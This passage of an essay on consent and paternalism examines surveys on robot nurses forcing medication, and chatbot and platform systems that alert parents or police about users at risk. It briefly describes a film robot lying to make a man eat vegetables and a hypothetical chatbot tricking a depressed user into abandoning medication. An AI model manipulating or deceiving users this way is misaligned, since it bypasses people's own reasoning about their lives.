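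The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought she would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others said they could at least ask her for her reasons. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. A 91-year-old said that with a robot she would not know whether a doctor had really ordered the drug. An 85-year-old man trusted another person, "a mammal like me", more than a robot.

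Two-thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. About half said they would hold a human nurse responsible for doing the same thing, but they were adamant that the robot itself was not to blame.

Their main complaint resembles Strawson's point about people who manage others instead of reasoning with them. It is partly about the robots they imagined in 2017. A robot with a current language model could explain the order and pass a question on to the doctor, but an explanation would not help the patient much if nothing he said could change what the robot did next.

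### Lena and Lena-X

The experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues used a story set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient under compulsory treatment refuses a medicine, and the chief physician tells the nurse that the patient must take it. The nurse is either a woman called Lena or a robot with a similar name, such as Lena-X. In some versions the nurse obeys by using force, and in others the nurse refuses the order. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten statements, for example that it was morally right, necessary or inhumane.

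In the first experiment, Study 2, 135 visitors to a public library rated forced medication almost a full point lower when the robot did it than when the woman did. When the nurse refused the order, they judged the robot and the woman about equally. The next three experiments changed the story further to see whether the gap would close.

| Study | Participants | Further change to the story | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
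|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 | None | 0.97 |
| 3 | 981 | Nurse is competent or incompetent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 4 | 267 | Patient lives or dies | 0.56 if the patient lives, 0.70 if not |
| 5 | 500 | Order comes from a human or an AI doctor | 1.44 for both doctors combined |

The test statistic for Study 5 suggests that its much larger figure is the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor, which would make the average gap about 0.7. The four samples add up to 1,883 people. The paper's abstract gives 2,150, which is what you get by counting Study 4 twice.

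### Competence, luck and orders

Study 3 tested whether people dislike a robot's use of force only because they assume that robots make mistakes. In an added passage, colleagues either praised the nurse's precision or complained of constant errors. The gap remained even when the robot was good at its job.

People made an exception for an incompetent human nurse, whom they wanted to obey the doctor, presumably because they did not trust her judgment. They still preferred an incompetent robot to leave the patient alone, and they judged its refusal more leniently than hers. This is odd, since a robot that keeps making mistakes has just as much reason to defer to a doctor. People may be more afraid of a faulty machine that uses force than of one that does nothing. In a further experiment, 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions also preferred a human nurse to obey if her colleagues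 disliked her. The disliked robot's main faults were a weak battery and constant updates, so we can learn little about robots from that comparison.

In Study 4, the patient either stays the same or dies of a sudden illness the next day, and nothing in the story links the death to the nurse's decision. People still rated every decision lower if the patient died. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge an act by results the person could not control. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?*, a summary of the research, adds that people held the human nurse more responsible for the death than the robot. Laakasuo thought this might be the most worrying finding. If people blame robots less, a hospital has a reason to give them the tasks nobody wants to be held responsible for.

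The University of Helsinki also states that people accepted forced medication by a human nurse. This overstates the main finding, which is only that people rated it higher than forced medication by a robot.

In half the stories in Study 5, the doctor in charge was an AI called Walter. An order from Walter did not make the robot nurse's use of force even less acceptable to people. But they approved more of refusing Walter than of refusing a human doctor, and they approved most of a robot nurse that refused him. So people do not approve of human and robot nurses who refuse roughly equally in every version.

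### A medicine the patient could do without

In every version, the nurse knows that the medicine is not absolutely indispensable. Disobeying the order therefore risks little, while obeying it means forcing a drug on somebody who could probably manage without it. This favours respecting the patient's refusal. People might answer differently about Harris, who will probably die without his antibiotic. Participants also never learn whether the patient has the capacity to refuse treatment.

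The wording may also have counted against the robot. Lena "decides", whereas the robot "calculates", which sounds colder. But the verb probably does not explain the whole gap, because the robot also calculates when it refuses the order, and people did not mind that.

A harder problem is that the nurse in this story respects the patient by refusing the doctor's order. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people may want robots that question orders, rather than robots that honour a patient's refusal in particular. A story in which the doctor tells the nurse to leave the patient alone, and the nurse medicates him anyway, would help to separate these two preferences.

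### Eight illnesses in America

In a study published in 2020, Vanderelst and Willems tested whether people could agree on rules for a care robot. They asked 223 people in the United States about Annie, who refuses a medicine and will develop a particular condition without it. For each of eight conditions, ranging from very mild ones to acute schizophrenia, people chose which of twelve responses by the robot they would permit.

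Respondents readily accepted a robot that repeated its request, and they rejected physical restraint for all eight conditions. For the three most severe conditions, they mostly agreed that the robot should record Annie's refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusted. They rejected most limits on her freedom when the illness was mild, but disagreed about them when she would develop acute schizophrenia, severe depression or severe Parkinson's disease. For about half of the combinations of illness and robot response, more than three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer.

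These answers partly make up for the weakness in the Finnish story, because people would not let the robot hold Annie down even though she will certainly become ill without her medicine. The rules also resemble those of Nao, the Andersons' pill-reminder robot.

However, none of the eight conditions was fatal, and the respondents did not rate a human nurse for comparison. English law sometimes allows staff to restrain and medicate a person with acute schizophrenia. The American respondents may have been stricter than that law about anyone using force, or only about robots using it, and their answers fit either explanation.

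### Approved of, but trusted less

Researchers in Portugal adapted Lena's story for a study of 524 people, including 316 Brazilians and 179 Portuguese, published in 2023. Lena is a nurse in some versions and a robot in others. She cares for a woman at home who is physically ill but has a clear mind, and who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena first explains why the woman should take it. She then either respects the woman's decision or says that she doesn't accept it and that the woman will have to take the medicine.

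People again preferred the Lena who respected the refusal, with an average approval of 5.16 out of 7 compared with 4.54 for the one who insisted. But this time they judged the robot no more harshly than the nurse, whichever choice it made. This may be because the robot insists in words and does not use force, or because it always gives a reason, which many of the Finnish residents thought a robot could not do. The researchers changed both at once and surveyed different countries, so it is unclear which change mattered.

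Participants also rated Lena as much warmer when she respected the refusal than when she insisted (4.88 against 3.39), but slightly less competent (4.83 against 5.14) and less trustworthy (5.11 against 5.37). The difference in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about the benefits of taking the medicine, and not when she had described the harm of not taking it.

The differences in competence and trust are small, but they show that trust in a machine is a poor guide to whether people think it has behaved well. This leaves a manufacturer with an awkward choice, because a robot designed to win moral approval would accept refusals, while one designed for the highest trust might explain the benefits and then insist.

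### Switching off life support

If people object specifically to robots overriding patients, they should be less critical of a robot that makes other hard medical decisions. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues studied how people judge such decisions in eight experiments with 5,837 participants (*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, 2025). Most concerned passive euthanasia, which means letting a patient die by withholding or withdrawing treatment.

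In the basic story, a man called Andy has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up. Approval for switching off his ventilator was lower when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale among 628 English speakers and by 0.52 points among 301 Czech speakers. When the doctor kept the ventilator running, both groups judged the robot and the human about equally. In later experiments with Finnish and English speakers, approval for switching it off also fell when an AI only recommended this and a human doctor decided.

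Andy has not refused anything, so people's objection to robots is wider than an objection to overriding refusals. The wider objection is hard to identify. Most people thought that switching off Andy's ventilator was the better choice, but they still marked the robot down for it. The idea that people are strict with robots that make the worse of two choices therefore fits the nurse who uses force but not this case. A wish for machines to refrain from acting on patients at all would not explain why, in a later experiment, a robot doctor also scored lower for never starting a treatment. Laakasuo and colleagues say that no existing theory predicts when the gap will appear.

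That later experiment is the most relevant to consent. It asked 830 people to consider a dying man who is conscious, feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks to die. Depending on the version, the doctor withholds a respirator, removes it, gives dangerous pain relief that kills him or gives him a lethal drug. Robot doctors scored significantly lower than human doctors in every version except the one with the respirator removed.

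The paper's abstract lists lethal injection among the cases where the gap disappears, but the detailed results show a gap there. For removing the respirator, the exception, the estimated difference was 0.29 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so the gap may be as large as in the other versions. People may care less about who carries out an act when the patient has requested it, but this result is slim evidence for that.

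Competence also seems to matter. When the story described both the human and the robot doctor as excellent, people approved about equally of either one switching off Andy's ventilator. The gap moved to the decision to keep it on, where people judged the robot more harshly than the human.

In the last experiment, 1,097 people judged AI doctors that used different kinds of algorithm. They preferred one that could explain its method, but only by 0.21 points, and Laakasuo and colleagues estimate that about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy would make up for the lack of an explanation. The Finnish residents cared a great deal about explanations, but they wanted to know why someone had ordered the drug, whereas the AI doctors explained how their algorithms worked.

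### Can a survey write the rules?

These findings matter to hospitals considering robot nurses, because if patients expect a robot to force medicine on them, some may stay away or hide that they have stopped taking their pills. But the people in these experiments spent a few minutes reading about somebody else, unlike the psychiatric patients who told researchers how coerced they had felt during their own admissions. Someone who dislikes the robot in a story might find a real one at the bedside reassuring, or far more frightening.

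In an invitation to a survey about care robots and privacy, Vanderelst and Willems wrote that widely varying answers would show that ethical behaviour is "a matter of opinion", in which case users might need to adjust their robots. Varying answers would not show this, because people may disagree only because some picture Annie as confused and others as lucid. Even if they pictured her the same way and still disagreed, one of them could be wrong. The user who adjusts the robot could also be a care home, in which case Annie may have no more say than before.

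Public agreement would not settle when a robot may override a patient either. The doctors who once treated refusal as proof of incapacity were wrong however many of them did it. The right to refuse is most useful to people whose refusals nearly everyone else thinks foolish, and a robot that followed majority opinion would override those refusals. MedEthEx took its answers from ethicists. If a robot took them from the public instead, a patient's refusal would still depend on other people's approval.

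People judged the robot more harshly than Lena, although an unwilling patient has to swallow the same unnecessary drug whoever forces it on him. Their scores don't show whether they were too hard on the robot or too easy on Lena. The care-home residents' reasons are more useful, because a hospital can check whether they apply to a particular machine. It can find out whether a patient is able to ask why he must take a drug and whether his answer can stop the robot from giving it, and it should ask the same about its nurses.

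## 2017 to 2026: platforms and chatbots that act when a user seems in danger

Robot nurses that force medicine on people are mainly hypothetical cases in surveys, but since 2017 technology companies have run software that searches what people write for signs of suicide or violence. The software passes the most worrying posts or chats to human reviewers. If the reviewers agree that someone is in danger, they may contact that person, a parent, a friend or the police, who may then visit the person's home. Usually nobody has asked the person whether they want help, so they have not had a chance to refuse it.

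### Facebook and the police

Facebook began testing a system to flag posts by users who seemed in danger in the United States in March 2017, and extended it to most other countries that November. Its software scored each post by its wording and by friends' replies, since a comment such as "Are you OK?" suggests that a friend is worried. This helped separate serious posts from students' jokes about homework. Reviewers could show the writer a list of helplines. If the writer seemed to be in immediate danger, reviewers could ask the local police for a welfare check, a visit to find out whether someone is safe.

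In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in the past year. Some of them are probably alive because of that help. But Facebook did not publish how many had really been in danger or how they fared afterwards, so readers cannot tell from the figure how often the visits helped.

Users had accepted Facebook's general terms, but the company never asked for their specific consent to the scanning or the police visits. Users could not turn the scanning off. Facebook did not run it in the European Union, where data protection law is stricter. In 2019 the health researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous asked in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* whether the program was medical research, which would normally need the consent of the people studied.

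The *New York Times* reported in December 2018 on a woman in Ohio who had written that she was going home to kill herself. Facebook called the police, and when they found her, she told them she had no such intention. The officer said she had to go to hospital for an assessment, either voluntarily or in custody. If he had legal grounds to detain her, this might not be coercion under Robert Nozick's definition. But she could not refuse the assessment, so going "voluntarily" would not have been consent.

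### Software on school computers

Many American schools use programs such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to monitor what pupils type on school laptops and accounts, often at night as well as during lessons. In December 2024 the *New York Times* described two cases. In Neosho, Missouri, a sixteen-year-old girl wrote to a friend one night that she was about to kill herself. The software alerted a school counsellor, the police woke her mother, and they got the girl to hospital after she had harmed herself. In the other case, officers came at night to question a seventeen-year-old about a poem she had written years before. Her mother called it one of the worst experiences of the girl's life.

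The software may have saved the first girl's life. The second girl was in no danger, and she may now be more careful about what she writes. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them no cause for concern. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation. Those numbers don't show whether the right pupils went to hospital, and there is little evidence that compulsory treatment has lasting benefits.

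Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed school staff for a 2023 report. Staff said the alerts had led them to pupils nobody had known were at risk, but the researchers found very little evidence on how accurate the programs were.

Parents can consent to many things for a child, but the mother in Neosho did not know the school was monitoring her daughter's laptop. Even a pupil who knows about the monitoring can hardly refuse a computer she needs for homework.

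### Danger to others and danger to oneself

Some users told ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, things they had told nobody else. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that its reviewers might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious harm to other people. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT were so private.

This comes close to Mill's harm principle, although OpenAI appealed to privacy and Mill to liberty. Mill did not apply his principle to children, and three weeks later OpenAI's chief executive also made an exception for them. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. For adults, he quoted the internal motto "Treat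 our adult users like adults". OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and treat anyone whose age was in doubt as under 18, so some adults would have to prove their age to be treated as adults.

A mass shooting in Canada then tested the rule on threats to others. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Reviewers banned it but did not tell the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in February 2026 police alleged Van Rootselaar, then 18, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" at the time. O'Leary said the company had since stopped requiring that a user mention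 a target, a method and a time, and would now refer the same account to the police.

The old threshold clearly missed someone dangerous, but one case is not enough to determine where the new one should be. Other users may have written similar things and harmed nobody, and under looser criteria the police will visit more of them too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. OpenAI did not say how many of those users were found to be planning violence.

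OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of the process. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff review the conversation in context and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may tell the parent about signs of acute distress. Adults who seem likely to harm only themselves get helpline numbers and encouragement to talk to someone they trust.

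In October 2026 OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat by itself if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the user's account if this happened repeatedly. Mistakenly applying either measure to a crime novelist would annoy him but do him much less harm than mistakenly reporting him to the police.

### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults choose someone for OpenAI to alert if they seem to be in serious danger. Suppose a woman who has been suicidal before names her brother. He has a week to accept. If the software later detects that she may be in serious danger, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify him and suggests ways for her to contact him herself. A small trained team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within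 an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends her brother a short message to tell him that self-harm came up in a worrying way and ask him to check on her, but does not show him what she wrote.

This is advance consent, and much better consent than Facebook or the schools obtained. She can give it while she is well, knowing who will hear about her and roughly what he will learn, and he has agreed to his part. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that no one will review the conversation or notify him unless she gets the warning.

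She can also remove her brother from the settings at any time, whereas Ulysses could not get his crew to untie him. If removing him during that hour stops the alert, her latest decision overrides her earlier one. That would protect her when the software has misread a dark joke, but it would also let her hide a real crisis from the one person she asked to watch for it. OpenAI could let users choose, when they sign up, whether removing a contact takes effect at once or after a day. A user who knows she pushes people away when ill might well choose the delay.

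She consented to the message, but not to what her brother does next. The sample message advises him to call the emergency services if he fears for her immediate safety, so the police may still come, although he knows her and can phone her first.

People can consent to ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature in advance only if they know about it. In September 2026 NPR reported that neither its reporter nor her editor, both familiar with ChatGPT, had ever received a notice about the feature. A producer who opened a new account didn't receive one either. When she asked the voice version about Trusted Contact, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that in typed chats ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users in distress. The company also said adoption was good but gave no figures.

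Asking a user to name an emergency contact during a crisis defeats much of the purpose, because she must then choose when she is least able to think. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked people with experience of suicidal thoughts what would help them, and they wanted to name someone "while they were thinking clearly". Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to name a contact if they had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Many suicidal people believe they are a burden, and may not want to burden a friend with an alert.

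### One alarm in eight

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. These two rates are invented, but a detector that achieved them would be a good one. Among a million users it would give these results:

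| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (1,500) | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not at risk (998,500) | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

P(at risk | alarm) = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 0.12

Only about one alarm in eight is right, because people who are not at risk are so numerous that even 1 per cent of them far outnumber the people who are. If every alarm brought the police, officers would visit more than seven people who were not suicidal for each one who was. Some of those visits would frighten people, and a few might cause serious harm, since American police have killed people during welfare checks.

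A company can accept many more mistakes when its response is mild. OpenAI sometimes shows users a small message such as "Just checking in", with a way to reach trained support, when its systems detect possible distress. Seven people in eight could ignore it. So a company should not use the same threshold for a message as for a call to the police.

Human reviewers can remove many false alarms. If they confirmed 90 per cent of the correct alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, they would pass on 1,215 people at risk and about 500 who were not, so about seven in ten of the people they passed on would be at risk. But they would also dismiss alarms about 135 people who were in danger, in addition to the 150 whom the software had missed. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, which at these rates would mean more than eleven million alarms a week. A small team could not read them all within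 an hour. OpenAI would need either a far more accurate detector or a much stricter threshold, and the stricter threshold would miss more people.

Even a correct alarm in this example shows only that someone has written about planning or intending suicide. Most people who write this will not attempt suicide that week. An officer who treated each alarm as a prediction of death would be wrong much more often than seven times in eight.

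### Teenagers, parents and the law

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American organisation Common Sense Media, worried about the opposite mistake, missing a user in danger. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the supposed teenager to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

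OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). If so, the missing alerts are weaker evidence that the controls fail, although a parent might assume they work as soon as the accounts are linked. The objection does not explain the missed referrals, because ChatGPT can suggest a helpline without being linked to a parent's account. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and says this did not affect its findings.

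The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history more than on how serious a message is. Waiting for a pattern would spare many families a false alarm, but it would miss a teenager who mentions suicide once. OpenAI also gives ChatGPT short safety summaries to help it recognise risks that emerge over time. OpenAI reports that these summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own tests. That is good, but an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone later.

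SB 243, the first of two California laws on what chatbot companies must do, took effect in January 2026 and covers adults as well as children. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Its definition of a companion chatbot includes some general-purpose chatbots. Users can ignore the referral, so the requirement doesn't override their choices. New York has had a similar requirement since November 2025.

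California's governor signed the second, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents have sued OpenAI. The company still supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Most of the law's requirements start in July 2027.

Accounts of the law differ on whether a company must tell parents. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, says the company must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's summary, that the company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. On this more detailed reading, a company could obey the law without telling the parents. That may protect a child whose parents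 are causing her distress, but it may also leave caring parents uninformed.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* adds that a company must notify a parent where practicable once it knows that a child has seriously harmed herself after conversations with a chatbot. By default, children may use a chatbot for no more than an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Fines run up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation. A company that does not check ages must apply the children's settings to everyone, so a chatbot might cut an adult off after two hours until he proves his age.

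Another California bill would have gone further, according to a summary from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). If a user twice expressed a credible crisis within 72 hours, the bill would have required a pause and a referral to a helpline. The pause might prompt the user to call a person instead. But it would also end a conversation that a suicidal user had chosen to have, perhaps when nobody else was awake, and he might learn not to mention suicide a second time.

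### Rules on manipulation and paternalism

A chatbot can also get someone to accept help by manipulating him. The European Union's AI Act has restricted this since February 2025. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold:

1. The technique distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision.
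2. It leads him to a decision he would not otherwise have made.
3. The distortion is material and not trivial.
4. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The fourth condition limits the ban a good deal. In *Robot & Frank*, the robot's lie to get Frank to eat vegetables does him no significant harm, so the ban would probably not apply. It would more likely apply to a chatbot that tricks a depressed user into giving up his medicine. The Act therefore protects people from harmful manipulation, but not from all manipulation meant for their own good.

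Under Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation. The treatment must follow the applicable law and medical standards, "for example" the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative. The recital leaves treatment without consent to medical law and does not create a right to it. It also would not help a company that offers a chatbot as a friendly companion and ignores the standards that apply to therapists.

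AI companies also write rules for their own models. OpenAI describes the aim of its rulebook, the Model Spec, as "maximizing helpfulness and user freedom" while keeping the risk of harm low. Under the Model Spec, if a user's plan seems to conflict with his own goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect his decision. It should not steer him towards an agenda of its own. If someone's life may be in danger, the model should offer safety advice without waiting to be asked. Even then, it should not threaten the user, try to intervene directly or claim to have reported him when it has no way to do so.

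So the model is supposed to stay within the conversation, while OpenAI's separate detection system may bring in reviewers, parents or the police. A user who has only seen ChatGPT politely accept his decisions could easily misunderstand who else might read his messages.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a constitution for its models in January 2026. It tells Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Claude may not influence people in ways that exploit their weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. It also may not tell white lies, so the robot's trick with the vegetables would break the rules.

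Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, but only if there are no signs of risk. A suicidal user therefore can't stop these suggestions, even though he may feel most strongly about them at that moment. This is a very small override, since he only has to read a sentence he didn't want, and it might save his life. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot stop it from directing people to emergency services when life is at risk.

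The models do not always follow the companies' rules. OpenAI admitted in October 2025 that ChatGPT failed to direct people to crisis resources 9 per cent of the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

### Should the company tell someone?

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that she hid how ill she was from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, but had confided in ChatGPT for months. The chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line, and nobody knows whether she called it. Wilcox told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human trained to assess the risk, and a chatbot's suggestion does not provide one.

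The case for telling someone is strong here, and a company that has the only warning is making a choice even if it does nothing. A friend who had read the same messages would probably have called her parents, and few people would blame him. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. This suggests that many of them, like Mill's man at the bridge, would be glad afterwards that somebody had stopped them.

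But Rottenberg might not have written those messages if she had expected ChatGPT to pass them on. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that chatbots appeal to people partly because people don't feel judged by them. Some young people already hide suicidal feelings from doctors after an involuntary commitment, and users could learn to hide them from a chatbot too. The company would then get no warning, and a user who could talk only to the chatbot would have nowhere left to talk. No one knows how many people would do this.

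Both arguments apply more strongly to some responses than to others. A helpline number does little to discourage people from talking, and an alert to someone the user has chosen probably discourages them only slightly more. Police visits could discourage many people, especially if most were mistakes. Threats to others are different, because the possible victims have not consented to the danger and cannot opt out of it. Even then, an alarm that is usually wrong is a reason for police to ask questions but a poor reason to arrest anyone.

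Lockman wants research on Trusted Contact before she believes it saves lives. OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Another count of referrals would add little to what Facebook published in 2018. Researchers would need to know how many people were in danger when somebody reached them, what happened to them afterwards, and whether people kept talking to the chatbot after an alert was sent about them.
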